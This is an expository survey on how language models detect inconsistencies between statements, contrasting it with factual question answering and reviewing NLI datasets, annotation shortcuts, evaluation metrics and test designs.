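# Detecting inconsistencies between statements, and how it differs from answering questions, in large language models

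## What consistency between statements means, and why knowing facts does not settle it

Two statements are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. A reader can tell that "The museum is closed all day on Mondays" and "The museum opens at nine on Mondays" are inconsistent without knowing which museum it is or when it really opens. Consistency detection means judging whether supplied statements can be true together. Researchers have used versions of this task to test language software since the 1990s, and they now use it to test large language models, which are systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language.

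The same models answer factual questions, which means saying what is true in the actual world, one question at a time, such as which country Salzburg is in or who was president of the United States in 1863. Doing this well does not guarantee that a model will notice when two statements clash, and most of the reason lies in the meaning of "inconsistent" rather than in any experimental result. Skill at other language tasks does not guarantee it either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that models able to follow long, clean chains of premises can still fail when the premises become inconsistent.

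### Strict, background-dependent and likely conflicts

The strictest standard of consistency comes from logic. Dowden's textbook chapter *Consistency and Inconsistency* calls a group of statements inconsistent if it is not possible for all of them to be true, where "possible" means roughly "conceivable while the words keep their normal meanings". Dowden's example is the pair "Everyone left the room" and "She is someone who is still in the room".

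The definition does not specify which statement is false, or whether both are. Logicians call two statements "contradictory" only if one must be true and the other false, such as "The house is all green" and "The house is not all green". "The house is all green" and "The house is all blue" are contrary, because they cannot both be true but would both be false if the house were white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "He is happy" and "He is sad" as another contrary pair. All of these pairs are inconsistent. Computer scientists tend to call any of them a "contradiction", so in papers on language models the word usually means an inconsistent pair.

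Few clashes in ordinary text are so clean. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, set "Mozart was born in Salzburg" beside "Mozart was born in Vienna". The statements conflict, yet "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" do not, and nothing in the syntax accounts for the difference. To see the conflict over his birth, a reader has to know that "Mozart" names one man in both sentences, that a person has only one place of birth, and that Vienna and Salzburg are separate places. Ritter and colleagues put such facts into a body of background knowledge, K. Two statements T and H that are compatible on their own contradict each other in the context of K when

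((K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H) ∨ ((K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T)

Here ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", ¬ is "not", and ⊨ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. The formula means that K together with T rules out H, or K together with H rules out T. These two conditions are equivalent, because each holds exactly when no possible situation makes K, T and H all true.

Whether two statements are inconsistent can depend on what K includes. Dowden points out that "Everybody left the room" and "John is still in the room" are inconsistent if John is a person, but both can be true if John is a teddy bear. K must also leave out the facts at issue. Dowden notes that any false statement is inconsistent with the facts, so if K contained every truth about the world, "Abraham Lincoln is a sumo wrestler" would be inconsistent with any other statement, and detecting inconsistencies would be the same as fact-checking.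 In the Mozart case, K includes the rule about birthplaces and a rough map of Austria, but not where Mozart was born.

A general stopping point is harder to define. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) sorted the inferences readers draw from a short text into three well-defined types and a fourth, less clearly defined type based on generally available world knowledge. K relies heavily on this fourth type.

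In *Finding contradictions in text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning proposed a looser standard, under which two statements contradict each other if they are very unlikely to be true together. They say the strict standard misses many pairs that people would call contradictory, such as "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to ...". Both could be true if each sold the other a boat, but a reader who found them in accounts of the same afternoon would conclude that someone had mixed up the buyer and the seller.

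Her guidelines ask annotators to imagine meeting the two passages in documents from the same time, and to call them contradictory if it seems "very unlikely that both passages could be true at the same time". Annotators assume by default that matching noun phrases refer to the same thing and that overlapping descriptions refer to the same event. In one example, the first passage reports a ferry collision that killed at least 28 people, and the second reports a ferry sinking that killed 100 or more. The guidelines label this pair a contradiction, although "at least 28" strictly allows for 100. In another example, one passage reports that a suicide bomber killed five people at a police station in Mosul, and the other reports that a car bomb killed five outside a police station south of Baghdad. The guidelines do not count this pair as a contradiction, since both reports could easily be true.

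Conflicts like the boat sale are defeasible, meaning that a further fact, such as a second boat, could remove them. Labels for such pairs depend on the labeler's sense of what is likely, so people can disagree about them. De Marneffe uses an even broader standard. If John thinks he is incompetent while his boss believes that John is not being given a chance, both reports may be true, and only the opinions inside them conflict. Unlike Zaenen and colleagues, she wants a system to flag the pair anyway. A model that called this pair consistent would be right by the logician's standard but wrong by hers, so a score means little unless one knows which standard the labels follow.

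### What the truth of each statement leaves open

Answering a factual question depends on what is true in the actual situation, whereas two statements are inconsistent if no possible situation would make both true. Knowing whether each statement is actually true therefore settles whether they are consistent only when both are true. If at least one is false, the pair may be consistent or inconsistent.

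Two true statements are always consistent, because the actual world is a possible situation in which both are true. Adding K doesn't change this, provided K is also true. In this case, knowing the facts is enough to establish consistency, without comparing the statements.

A true statement and a false one can be consistent or inconsistent with each other. For example, "Oslo is north of Rome" is true, and it is inconsistent with the false statement "Rome is north of Oslo". But it is consistent with "Rome is the capital of Spain", which is also false, because Rome could have been Spain's capital and still been south of Oslo.

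Two false statements can also be either consistent or inconsistent with each other. Dowden offers "Abraham Lincoln is my mother" and "Abraham Lincoln is your mother", which are both false but consistent, since the speaker and the listener might be siblings. "Mozart was born in Vienna" and "Mozart was born in Prague" are also both false, but they are inconsistent if we assume that a person is born in only one city.

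No rule, then, can determine from two statements' truth values alone whether they are consistent in every case. A system that labeled every statement true or false without error could tell from those labels that two true statements are consistent, but it could not judge any pair containing a false one. To judge those pairs, it would have to work out how things would be if the false statement were true. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003) draw the same distinction between knowing what the world would be like if a text were true and being able to tell whether it is true. Their example is a statement that there is no greatest pair of prime numbers of a certain kind. They know how things would have to be for the statement to be true, but have no idea how to tell whether it is.

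A system can also detect an inconsistency without knowing the relevant facts. "X is north of Y" and "Y is north of X" are inconsistent whatever X and Y are, even if they are invented towns. A system needs to know only that two places cannot each be north of the other, so it could in principle judge every pair of this sort correctly and still fail every geography question. Dowden gives a similar example with three people, each said to be taller than the next in a ring, though sets of three or more statements bring difficulties of their own.

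### How far the two abilities overlap

Many real conflicts need K, however, which complicates this neat separation. Ritter and colleagues came to this view by looking for contradictions among statements that another system had extracted from 117 million web pages. Their program looked for relations that should have a single value, such as a person's birthplace, and then for people for whom the statements contained several. Of the 70 extracted statements about Mozart's birthplace, 66 gave Salzburg, three gave Germany and one gave Vienna.

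Most of the apparent contradictions that Ritter and colleagues collected this way were consistent after all. For example, Mozart was born in both Salzburg and Austria, and he died of both renal failure and kidney disease. One John Smith was born in 1997 and a different John Smith in 1883. If a program has no record that Vienna and Salzburg are separate places, it will miss a conflict, and if it has no record that Salzburg is in Austria, it may report a conflict that isn't there. Ritter and colleagues concluded that background knowledge is essential to the task.

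They are surely right about open-ended text, but the knowledge in these examples is mostly about how places, names and causes relate to each other. Judging the examples never requires knowing where Mozart was born, so someone who had never heard of him could do just as well. Some conflicts need no outside facts. In *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), a collection of 449 documents with planted contradictions, annotators labelled 54 documents as having conflicts that require external world knowledge, such as a road placed in New York in one sentence and California in another. Because the contradictions were planted, this count is a poor guide to how often such conflicts occur naturally, but it shows that a test can largely avoid them.

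The overlap matters most when a model fails. Condoravdi and colleagues imagine a reader who does not know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant. That reader will not see that an instruction to uproot one is also an instruction to uproot the other, and they regard this as a gap in the reader's knowledge of botany, not of language. Readers can miss conflicts for the same reason. If a model accepts both "There is no belladonna in this garden" and "Deadly nightshade grows by the garden wall", it may not know that the plants are the same, or it may know this but fail to use it. A test can separate these explanations by asking about the plant names on their own, or by using statements that require no botany.

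### The fact-only shortcut

Stored facts can also raise a score. A system that uses the fact-only shortcut labels a pair inconsistent whenever either statement contradicts a fact it has stored, without comparing the two.

This shortcut works well on some tests. Suppose a researcher creates 50 inconsistent pairs by taking two true statements each time and changing one so that it contradicts the other, then adds 50 pairs of true statements that are consistent. A system that knows all the facts and uses the shortcut scores 100%, because it flags the 50 changed pairs, each of which contains a falsehood, and clears the other 50.

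If half of the consistent pairs also contain a false statement ("Oslo is north of Rome" with "Rome is the capital of Spain"), the shortcut still flags all 50 inconsistent pairs, but it also flags 25 consistent ones, so it scores 75%. If every consistent pair contained a false statement, the score would fall to 50%, the same as random guessing. With equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs, the score is 1 − f/2, where f is the share of consistent pairs that contain a false statement.

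If a system knows all the facts, the shortcut of flagging every pair that contains a false statement produces only false alarms. Two inconsistent statements cannot both be true, so the system will catch every inconsistent pair, however subtle the inconsistency. A test can therefore expose the shortcut only if some of its consistent pairs contain false statements. If the consistent pairs contain only true statements, the system can pass by checking facts alone.

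Gaps in a system's knowledge change the scores less than one might expect. A system that recognises 90% of false statements and never mistakes a true one for false scores 95% when all the consistent pairs are true, 72.5% when half of them contain a falsehood, and 50% when all of them do. The other way to prevent a system from using truth as a shortcut for consistency is to use statements about invented things, about which it has no stored facts.

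### Contradiction as a minimum test of understanding

Interest in such scores goes back to an older argument about how to tell whether a machine understands what it reads. In 1996, the FraCaS project, a European research effort in computational semantics, held that drawing inferences is a central part of knowing what sentences mean, and wrote a set of inference problems for testing software. MacCartney later put the problems into machine-readable form in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. Each of the 346 problems has one or more premises, and nearly all have a question. For example, if "No delegate finished the report" is true, the answer to "Did any delegate finish the report on time?" is no.

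Few problems in the collection involve contradiction. The answer is a plain "no" in only 31 problems (9%), compared with 180 where it is a plain "yes". A program that cannot detect contradictions could get all 31 wrong and still score well.

Condoravdi and colleagues, at the research company PARC, put more emphasis on contradiction. Their example is "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing". Someone who does not recognise that these sentences conflict cannot have understood both. The researchers call the ability to detect such relations "a minimal, necessary criterion" for understanding, but not a sufficient one. On their account, understanding a text involves relating it to the world and to other texts, and a test of contradiction detection directly measures only the second.

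Part of their case appeals to intuition, and the rest comes from logic, where the meaning of a sentence is tied to the situations that would make it true. Two sentences contradict each other when no situation would make both true. A system that can find contradictions in general therefore has some grasp of what the world would have to be like for each sentence to be true, even if it cannot determine which one is.

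PARC was working on a database of repair tips that engineers had written for printers and photocopiers. Duplicate and inconsistent advice had built up in it over the years. A program that flags two conflicting tips helps the people who maintain the database, even if it cannot determine which tip would fix the machine.

If understanding brings the ability to detect contradictions, then a system without that ability lacks understanding, but a system that scores well on a contradiction test does not necessarily understand. Condoravdi and colleagues compare the problem to measles. Curing measles clears up the spots, but so does bleaching them or covering them with make-up, and a test based only on spots would count all three as cures. A high score on a contradiction test is evidence of understanding only if the test rules out easier ways of getting that score.

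Besides the fact-only shortcut, a system can rely on surface wording. De Marneffe observes that a system can often detect conflicts based on antonyms, negation or mismatched numbers without fully understanding the sentences. For example, if two sentences are nearly identical but one contains "not", that word is a strong clue that they conflict. Researchers look for such clues with a single-statement baseline, a system that sees only one statement of each pair and so cannot compare them.

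A system can understand a pair of sentences and still give an answer that is marked wrong, either because it lacks background knowledge or because the sentences have more than one reading. Condoravdi and colleagues treat "Corrosion caused intermittent electrical contact" and "Corrosion prevented continuous electrical contact" as two ways of reporting the same fault. In a footnote, they add that the sentences conflict if the first means that corrosion occasionally made an unwanted contact and the second means that it broke a wanted one. A system that flagged the pair as inconsistent may have used that reading.

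### Consistency among a model's own answers

Consistency detection is different from answer consistency. A model's answers to related questions are consistent if they can all be true together, whether or not the model notices. In consistency detection, the model judges whether statements it is given are consistent with each other.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tests detection in its simplest form, with a prompt that lists statements and allows two replies, CONSISTENT or INCONSISTENT. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures something closer to answer consistency. Its method has a model write several explanations assuming a claim is true and several more assuming it is false. A separate program, built to judge how one sentence bears on another, then estimates the probability of contradiction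 between each explanation in one group and each in the other, in both orders, and the method averages the results. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct capital should mention Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations will agree. The model never has to compare the explanations itself, because the separate program does that.

Knowing facts helps a model keep its own answers consistent far more than it helps the model detect inconsistencies between statements. True statements are always consistent with one another, so a model that answered every question correctly would never contradict itself, even if it never compared its answers. It might still miss a conflict between two false statements from someone else. A model can also give false answers that are consistent with one another. And a model that is excellent at detecting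 conflicts in a document may contradict itself from one conversation to the next, because nobody has given it both answers to compare.

Published terms do little to separate fact-checking from detecting contradictions between statements, so the wording of a study's prompt is often a better guide to what it measured than the name of the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a "factual contradiction" as a claim that conflicts with reliable information about the real world. This describes a single false statement, and finding it is fact-checking. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) uses separate prompts for the two tasks. One prompt is for checking whether a single statement, such as "Indira Gandhi was the Chief Minister of Gujarat", contains anything false. The other is for checking whether any of several statements contradict each other.

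### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A system can miss real conflicts or flag ones that don't exist, so one percentage is rarely enough to describe its performance. The table below shows a made-up test of eight pairs of statements. The system scores each pair between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning inconsistency is more likely, and flags any pair that scores above 0.5.

| Pair | Correct label | Score | Flagged? |
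|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inconsistent | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | inconsistent | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | consistent | 0.70 | yes |
| 4 | inconsistent | 0.60 | yes |
| 5 | consistent | 0.40 | no |
| 6 | inconsistent | 0.30 | no |
| 7 | consistent | 0.20 | no |
| 8 | consistent | 0.10 | no |

The detection rate is the share of inconsistent items that the system flags. Here it flags three of four (pairs 1, 2 and 4), or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent items that it wrongly flags. Here it wrongly flags one of four (pair 3), or 25%. Both rates depend on the cut-off. If the system flagged everything above 0.25, it would catch all four inconsistent pairs, but its false-alarm rate would rise to 50%.

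AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent item a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. With four inconsistent pairs and four consistent pairs, there are 16 comparisons. Pairs 1 and 2 score higher than all four consistent pairs, pair 4 scores higher than three of them, and pair 6 scores higher than two. That makes 13 out of 16, so the AUROC is about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

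A model can have high accuracy and still wrongly flag many coherent statements. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave 85 statements to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Only 17 were coherent, and the rest were contradictions, paradoxes or puzzles with no settled answer. The model correctly classified 82.4% of the statements as coherent or not coherent. It caught 92.6% of those that were not coherent, but it also flagged 10 of the 17 coherent ones, a false-alarm rate of 58.8%. Flagging every statement would have given an accuracy of 80%.

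The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues asked 2023 models to judge whether a document contradicted itself and to quote the evidence. On the yes-or-no judgements, LLaMAv2 had an F1 of 65% and GPT-4 only 54%. Their counts imply that LLaMAv2 had a detection rate of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of about 98%, so it called nearly every document contradictory. GPT-4's detection rate was about 38% and its false-alarm rate about 6%.

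## Sentence-pair tests and the shortcuts that pass them

Much of what researchers know about how systems can pass a contradiction test without comparing the statements comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either.

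Two sentences labeled a contradiction are inconsistent in either order. Order matters for entailment; for example, "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the other way round. Entailed and neutral pairs are normally both consistent. The task therefore includes detecting inconsistency, but it also requires a system to distinguish entailed pairs from neutral ones, and the usual accuracy figure combines the two skills.

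### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times larger than its predecessors. The first sentence in each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new ones for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

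The photo helped establish whether two sentences describe the same event. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific conflicts with a report that one sank in the Atlantic only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues point out that if annotators never assume a shared event, they will find contradictions only between broad general claims. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about someone's lunch. Workers captioning a single photo can reasonably assume that both sentences describe the same scene. One of them read "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and wrote "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five people who labeled this pair called it a contradiction, though logically both sentences could be true of different cars.

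Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. Five of the ten appear only in the test material, so a system also has to handle kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Both collections were built for earlier systems, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

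### Words that give the answer away

Writing three sentences for every caption is dull, and people find ways to do it quickly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the resulting habits with three hypotheses written for one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis leaves out most of the details and mentions only that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one adds a motive, that the woman has a family to support. The contradiction relies on the word "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

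Thousands of workers taking the same easy routes leave a pattern that a program can learn.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the pattern word by word. For a word w and a label l, they calculated

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of the word's appearances in hypotheses that carry that label. A word that gave nothing away would score about one third for each label. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, because a person who is asleep cannot be doing whatever the caption describes. Even "cat" pointed to contradiction 84% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues put that down to the number of dogs in the original photos.

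In MultiNLI, too, a model can use negation as a clue to contradiction, though not a reliable one. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs, and both of the contradictions use a negative: "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" and "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all". However, one of the neutral hypotheses also contains "not".

### What one sentence is worth

A direct way to measure these cues is to hide the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network. The table compares the accuracy of these two models with that of always choosing the most common label and that of the best published systems of the time, which used both sentences.

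| Test | Most common label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | Best system reading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| MultiNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 83.2% |

The single-statement baseline sees only the hypothesis, not the premise, yet it scores about 67% on SNLI. A system that labelled half of the pairs correctly and chose labels at random for the rest would get about the same score.

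Poliak and colleagues tested the network on ten collections, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The other four may still contain shortcuts, because they are the four smallest, with roughly 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the network may have had too few examples to learn from.

Some cues came from grammar or background knowledge rather than vocabulary. In one collection, a program had made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping a word, which left a good number of them ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"), so bad grammar became a clue to the label. In another, the hypotheses were claims about whether something was aware, sentient or in motion. The network correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient", as would anyone who knows what a campaign is. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of case, because background knowledge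 is a legitimate part of understanding language, even though using it here means ignoring the premise. The distinction matters less for a test of consistency, since a system that rejects a sentence for being absurd has not compared it with the premise.

Systems that read both sentences might still have scored well without using these cues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The strongest of the three full systems they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar kinds of text, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

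The drop suggests that the system relied on the cues. But a system using only the classifier's cues would have got every hard pair wrong, so a score of 72.7% means that it also used the premise. Some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too, which would make the drop larger. The published scores were probably inflated, but the split cannot show by how much.

Removing the easy pairs doesn't fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral pairs and becomes a clue to those labels. The individual pairs are fine, but dataset builders need to balance how often each cue appears with each label.

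### Sentences that share their words

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were labeling a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong label if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

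Their test, called HANS, targets three versions of the rule:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The words appear in an unbroken run | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| The words form a complete grammatical unit | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

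HANS has 10,000 pairs for each rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MultiNLI, including Google's language model BERT. All four were almost perfect where the rule worked, but they mostly scored under 10% where it failed. Random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swapped subject and object right, and these pairs are built just like de Marneffe's example of Sally and John selling each other a boat.

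People found the test harder than MultiNLI. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, but unlike the models, their accuracy was nearly equal on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The training data explains much of the result. In MultiNLI's training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that supported the broadest rule and 261 that contradicted it, and 133 of those 261 had a negation in the premise that a system could treat as a separate cue. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, scores on HANS rose sharply for most kinds of pair. But when the added pairs included only passives that were not entailed, BERT still scored 0% on one kind of entailed passive sentence, apparently because it had replaced one rule of thumb with another.

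HANS labels sentence pairs only as entailment or non-entailment, so it does not measure contradiction detection separately. McCoy and colleagues used two labels because they often could not decide whether a pair was contradictory or neutral. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge. A system that fails HANS treats shared wording as agreement. It would presumably miss conflicts between sentences built from the same words, but HANS scores do not measure how often.

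Shared wording seems to mislead later systems less. In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short passages supporting different answers to the same question, then tested whether other systems detected the conflicts. Sometimes they edited a passage to support a rival answer, leaving most of the other words unchanged. Large language models and inference classifiers detected conflicts between these near-copies more easily than conflicts between independently worded passages. The results are only loosely comparable to those from HANS, because a changed name is a more obvious difference than a changed word order.

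The main weakness of these systems was that they missed conflicts. When GPT-4 flagged a pair of sentence-length passages, it was right 91.8% of the time, but it caught only 65.6% of the conflicts. Claude 3 Sonnet caught 73.4%. A classifier trained specifically for natural language inference caught 91.9%, and 86.0% of its flags were right. It counted a pair as conflicting whenever "contradiction" scored above "entailment".

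### When the hypothesis is already familiar

The classifiers of 2018 learned their cues from each test's training pairs. A large language model may see few such pairs or none, but it also learns cues from the enormous amount of other text it was trained on. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two biases whose effects on scores look similar, one from how people built the test and the other from the model's general training.

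McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tried to measure the second kind. They call a hypothesis "attested" if it is likely to appear in some form in the model's training text. Since they could not search that text, they had the model label each hypothesis, shown on its own, as true, false or unknown.

They then altered the premises so that most no longer entailed their hypotheses. One of their original pairs has the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", which follows. In the altered version the premise becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", which gives no reason to think he was a politician. The names and the hypothesis stay the same, but "entailment" is now the wrong answer. Because they chose the replacement premises at random, 9.6% still entailed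 the hypothesis in a check by hand, which inflates the error rates somewhat.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the altered pairs whose hypothesis it classified as attested and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA 65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM 540B. Neither of those had gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so McKenna and colleagues trace the effect to the original training on text.

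Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true did not help much. The model became slightly more cautious overall, but its error rates were 39.0% and 17.6%, still a ratio of 2.2.

The effect can make a test score nearly meaningless. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that remembers that Google owns YouTube gets this right. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", even though both are true, because a company can come to own something without buying it. McKenna and colleagues sorted a whole test into pairs where memory helps and pairs where it misleads. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, then repeated the test with the names replaced by labels such as "location X".

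| Model | Real names, memory helps | Real names, memory misleads | Names replaced, memory helps | Names replaced, memory misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With real names, GPT-3.5 scores very well on one half of the test and close to guessing on the other. Replacing the names narrows the gap between the halves for all three models, partly by lowering scores that memory had raised, but the gap remains wide for GPT-3.5.

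Removing the names also revealed that the models used word frequency as a cue. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm an unrelated hypothesis when its wording was more common in English than the premise's. Rare words are often more specific than common ones ("sprint" versus "run"), and specific statements tend to entail general ones. Word frequency is therefore a decent guide to the direction of an entailment, but it doesn't indicate whether two statements are related.

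McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller check on GPT-4. Its F1 score was 85.1% where memory helped and 67.6% where it misled. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored 70.3% and 62.0%, so GPT-4 beat that baseline by 14.8 and 5.6 points. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

One remedy is to replace names. Another, which researchers have tried on other tasks, is to add examples that contradict real-world facts. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* instead tries, in effect, to use the model's preference for familiar facts. Its method has the model generate alternative versions of the question that are factual, and uses the answers to these as extra evidence about the original.

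A system using the fact-only shortcut flags a pair as contradictory because one statement is false. The attestation bias has nearly the opposite effect, because a model with this bias accepts a hypothesis for being true and so could miss a conflict between that hypothesis and a false premise. McKenna and colleagues did not count such cases, since their scoring merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single answer.

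### Groups of four that one input cannot pass

A test can be designed so that cues in a single statement don't help. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) does this for a system that checks whether a radiologist's written report disagrees with evidence from the image. The evidence is a list of nine scores from an image classifier, one for each possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs.

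They had learned that it was needed from an earlier version of the test, in which they inserted errors into the reports. A model that saw only the report achieved an F1 of 90.5%, so the inserted errors were evidently recognizable without the scores.

So they left the reports unchanged and varied which list of scores each was paired with. Each group combines two real reports with two real lists in all four ways. In the example below, only atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung) can cause a conflict, because the lists agree with both reports on the other eight findings.

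| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report: "no atelectasis" | inconsistent | consistent |
| Report: "atelectasis is present" | consistent | inconsistent |

A system that sees only the report must give the same answer to both pairs in a row, because both contain the same report. One pair is consistent and the other is not, so the system gets exactly one right, whatever cues the report's wording contains. The same is true of the columns for a system that sees only the scores. Either system scores 50% on items and never gets all four pairs in a group right.

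Cheng and colleagues ran three single-input systems, and all scored 50% on items and 0% on groups. The arithmetic guarantees these scores, so they confirm only that the groups were assembled properly. The group score is still a useful addition because a high one is hard to get by luck. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would also average 50% on items, but would complete only one group in sixteen.

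Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters for the task, and it got 98.5% of items and 94.4% of groups right across 131 groups. A checker using keywords and rules about negation got 80.5% of items and 56.5% of groups right. Without the special training, the same language model got 52.7% of items and no groups right. It flagged most pairs whether or not they were inconsistent, including 224 of the 262 inconsistent pairs and 210 of the 262 consistent ones.

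The design leaves room for shortcuts that use both inputs crudely. If a report mentions no abnormality and any score is high, the two are probably inconsistent, and a system can notice this without identifying which finding is at issue. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier on summaries of this kind. It scored 94.0% in groups where the shortcut was available and 56.3% in groups where another finding in the report made it less useful. The trained language model scored 98.8% and 98.3%, so this shortcut does not explain its success. One weakness is that a program produced the labels from the report wording and the scores, and no clinician checked them. The labels record whether the report matches the scores, either of which could be medically wrong.

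The same layout would work for ordinary sentences. For example, a test could pair each of "The parcel weighs two kilos" and "The parcel weighs nine kilos" with both "The parcel weighs less than five kilos" and "The parcel weighs more than five kilos". Two of the four pairs are consistent, and every sentence appears in one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair.

The parcel has to be unfamiliar, because a system that already knew the facts could pass without comparing the sentences. If they were about the height of Mount Everest, it could mark each one true or false separately and flag the pairs whose marks differed. It would score 100% on both items and groups, because the two true statements are consistent, the two false ones happen to be consistent as well, and each mixed pair conflicts. Balanced groups prevent a system from relying on cues in a single statement, but not from using stored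 facts, so a test also has to rule those out, for instance by using invented subjects.

### Surprise at a word

Language models calculate how likely each possible next word is, which suggests a way to look for contradictions without asking the model anything. If a model has read that a woman is asleep, then "running" should come as more of a surprise than "dreaming". Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested the idea with the standard measure

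surprisal(w | C) = −log P(w | C)

where P(w | C) is the probability of word w after the preceding text C. A word that the model considers certain has a surprisal of zero, and rarer continuations score higher. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a one-in-eight chance scores 3.

One study put each pair into the frame "Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]", averaged the surprisal of the main words in the hypothesis, and called the pair a contradiction if the average was above a cut-off. It tested four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with three or four billion parameters. On 1,000 SNLI pairs, half of them contradictions, the AUROC was between 67% and 70%. With a cut-off chosen on separate SNLI pairs, accuracy was between 61% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Sentence length, one of the old SNLI cues, doesn't explain these results, since it did no better than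 guessing on its own. Give-away words might still explain them, because some of those words may be surprising with or without the premise.

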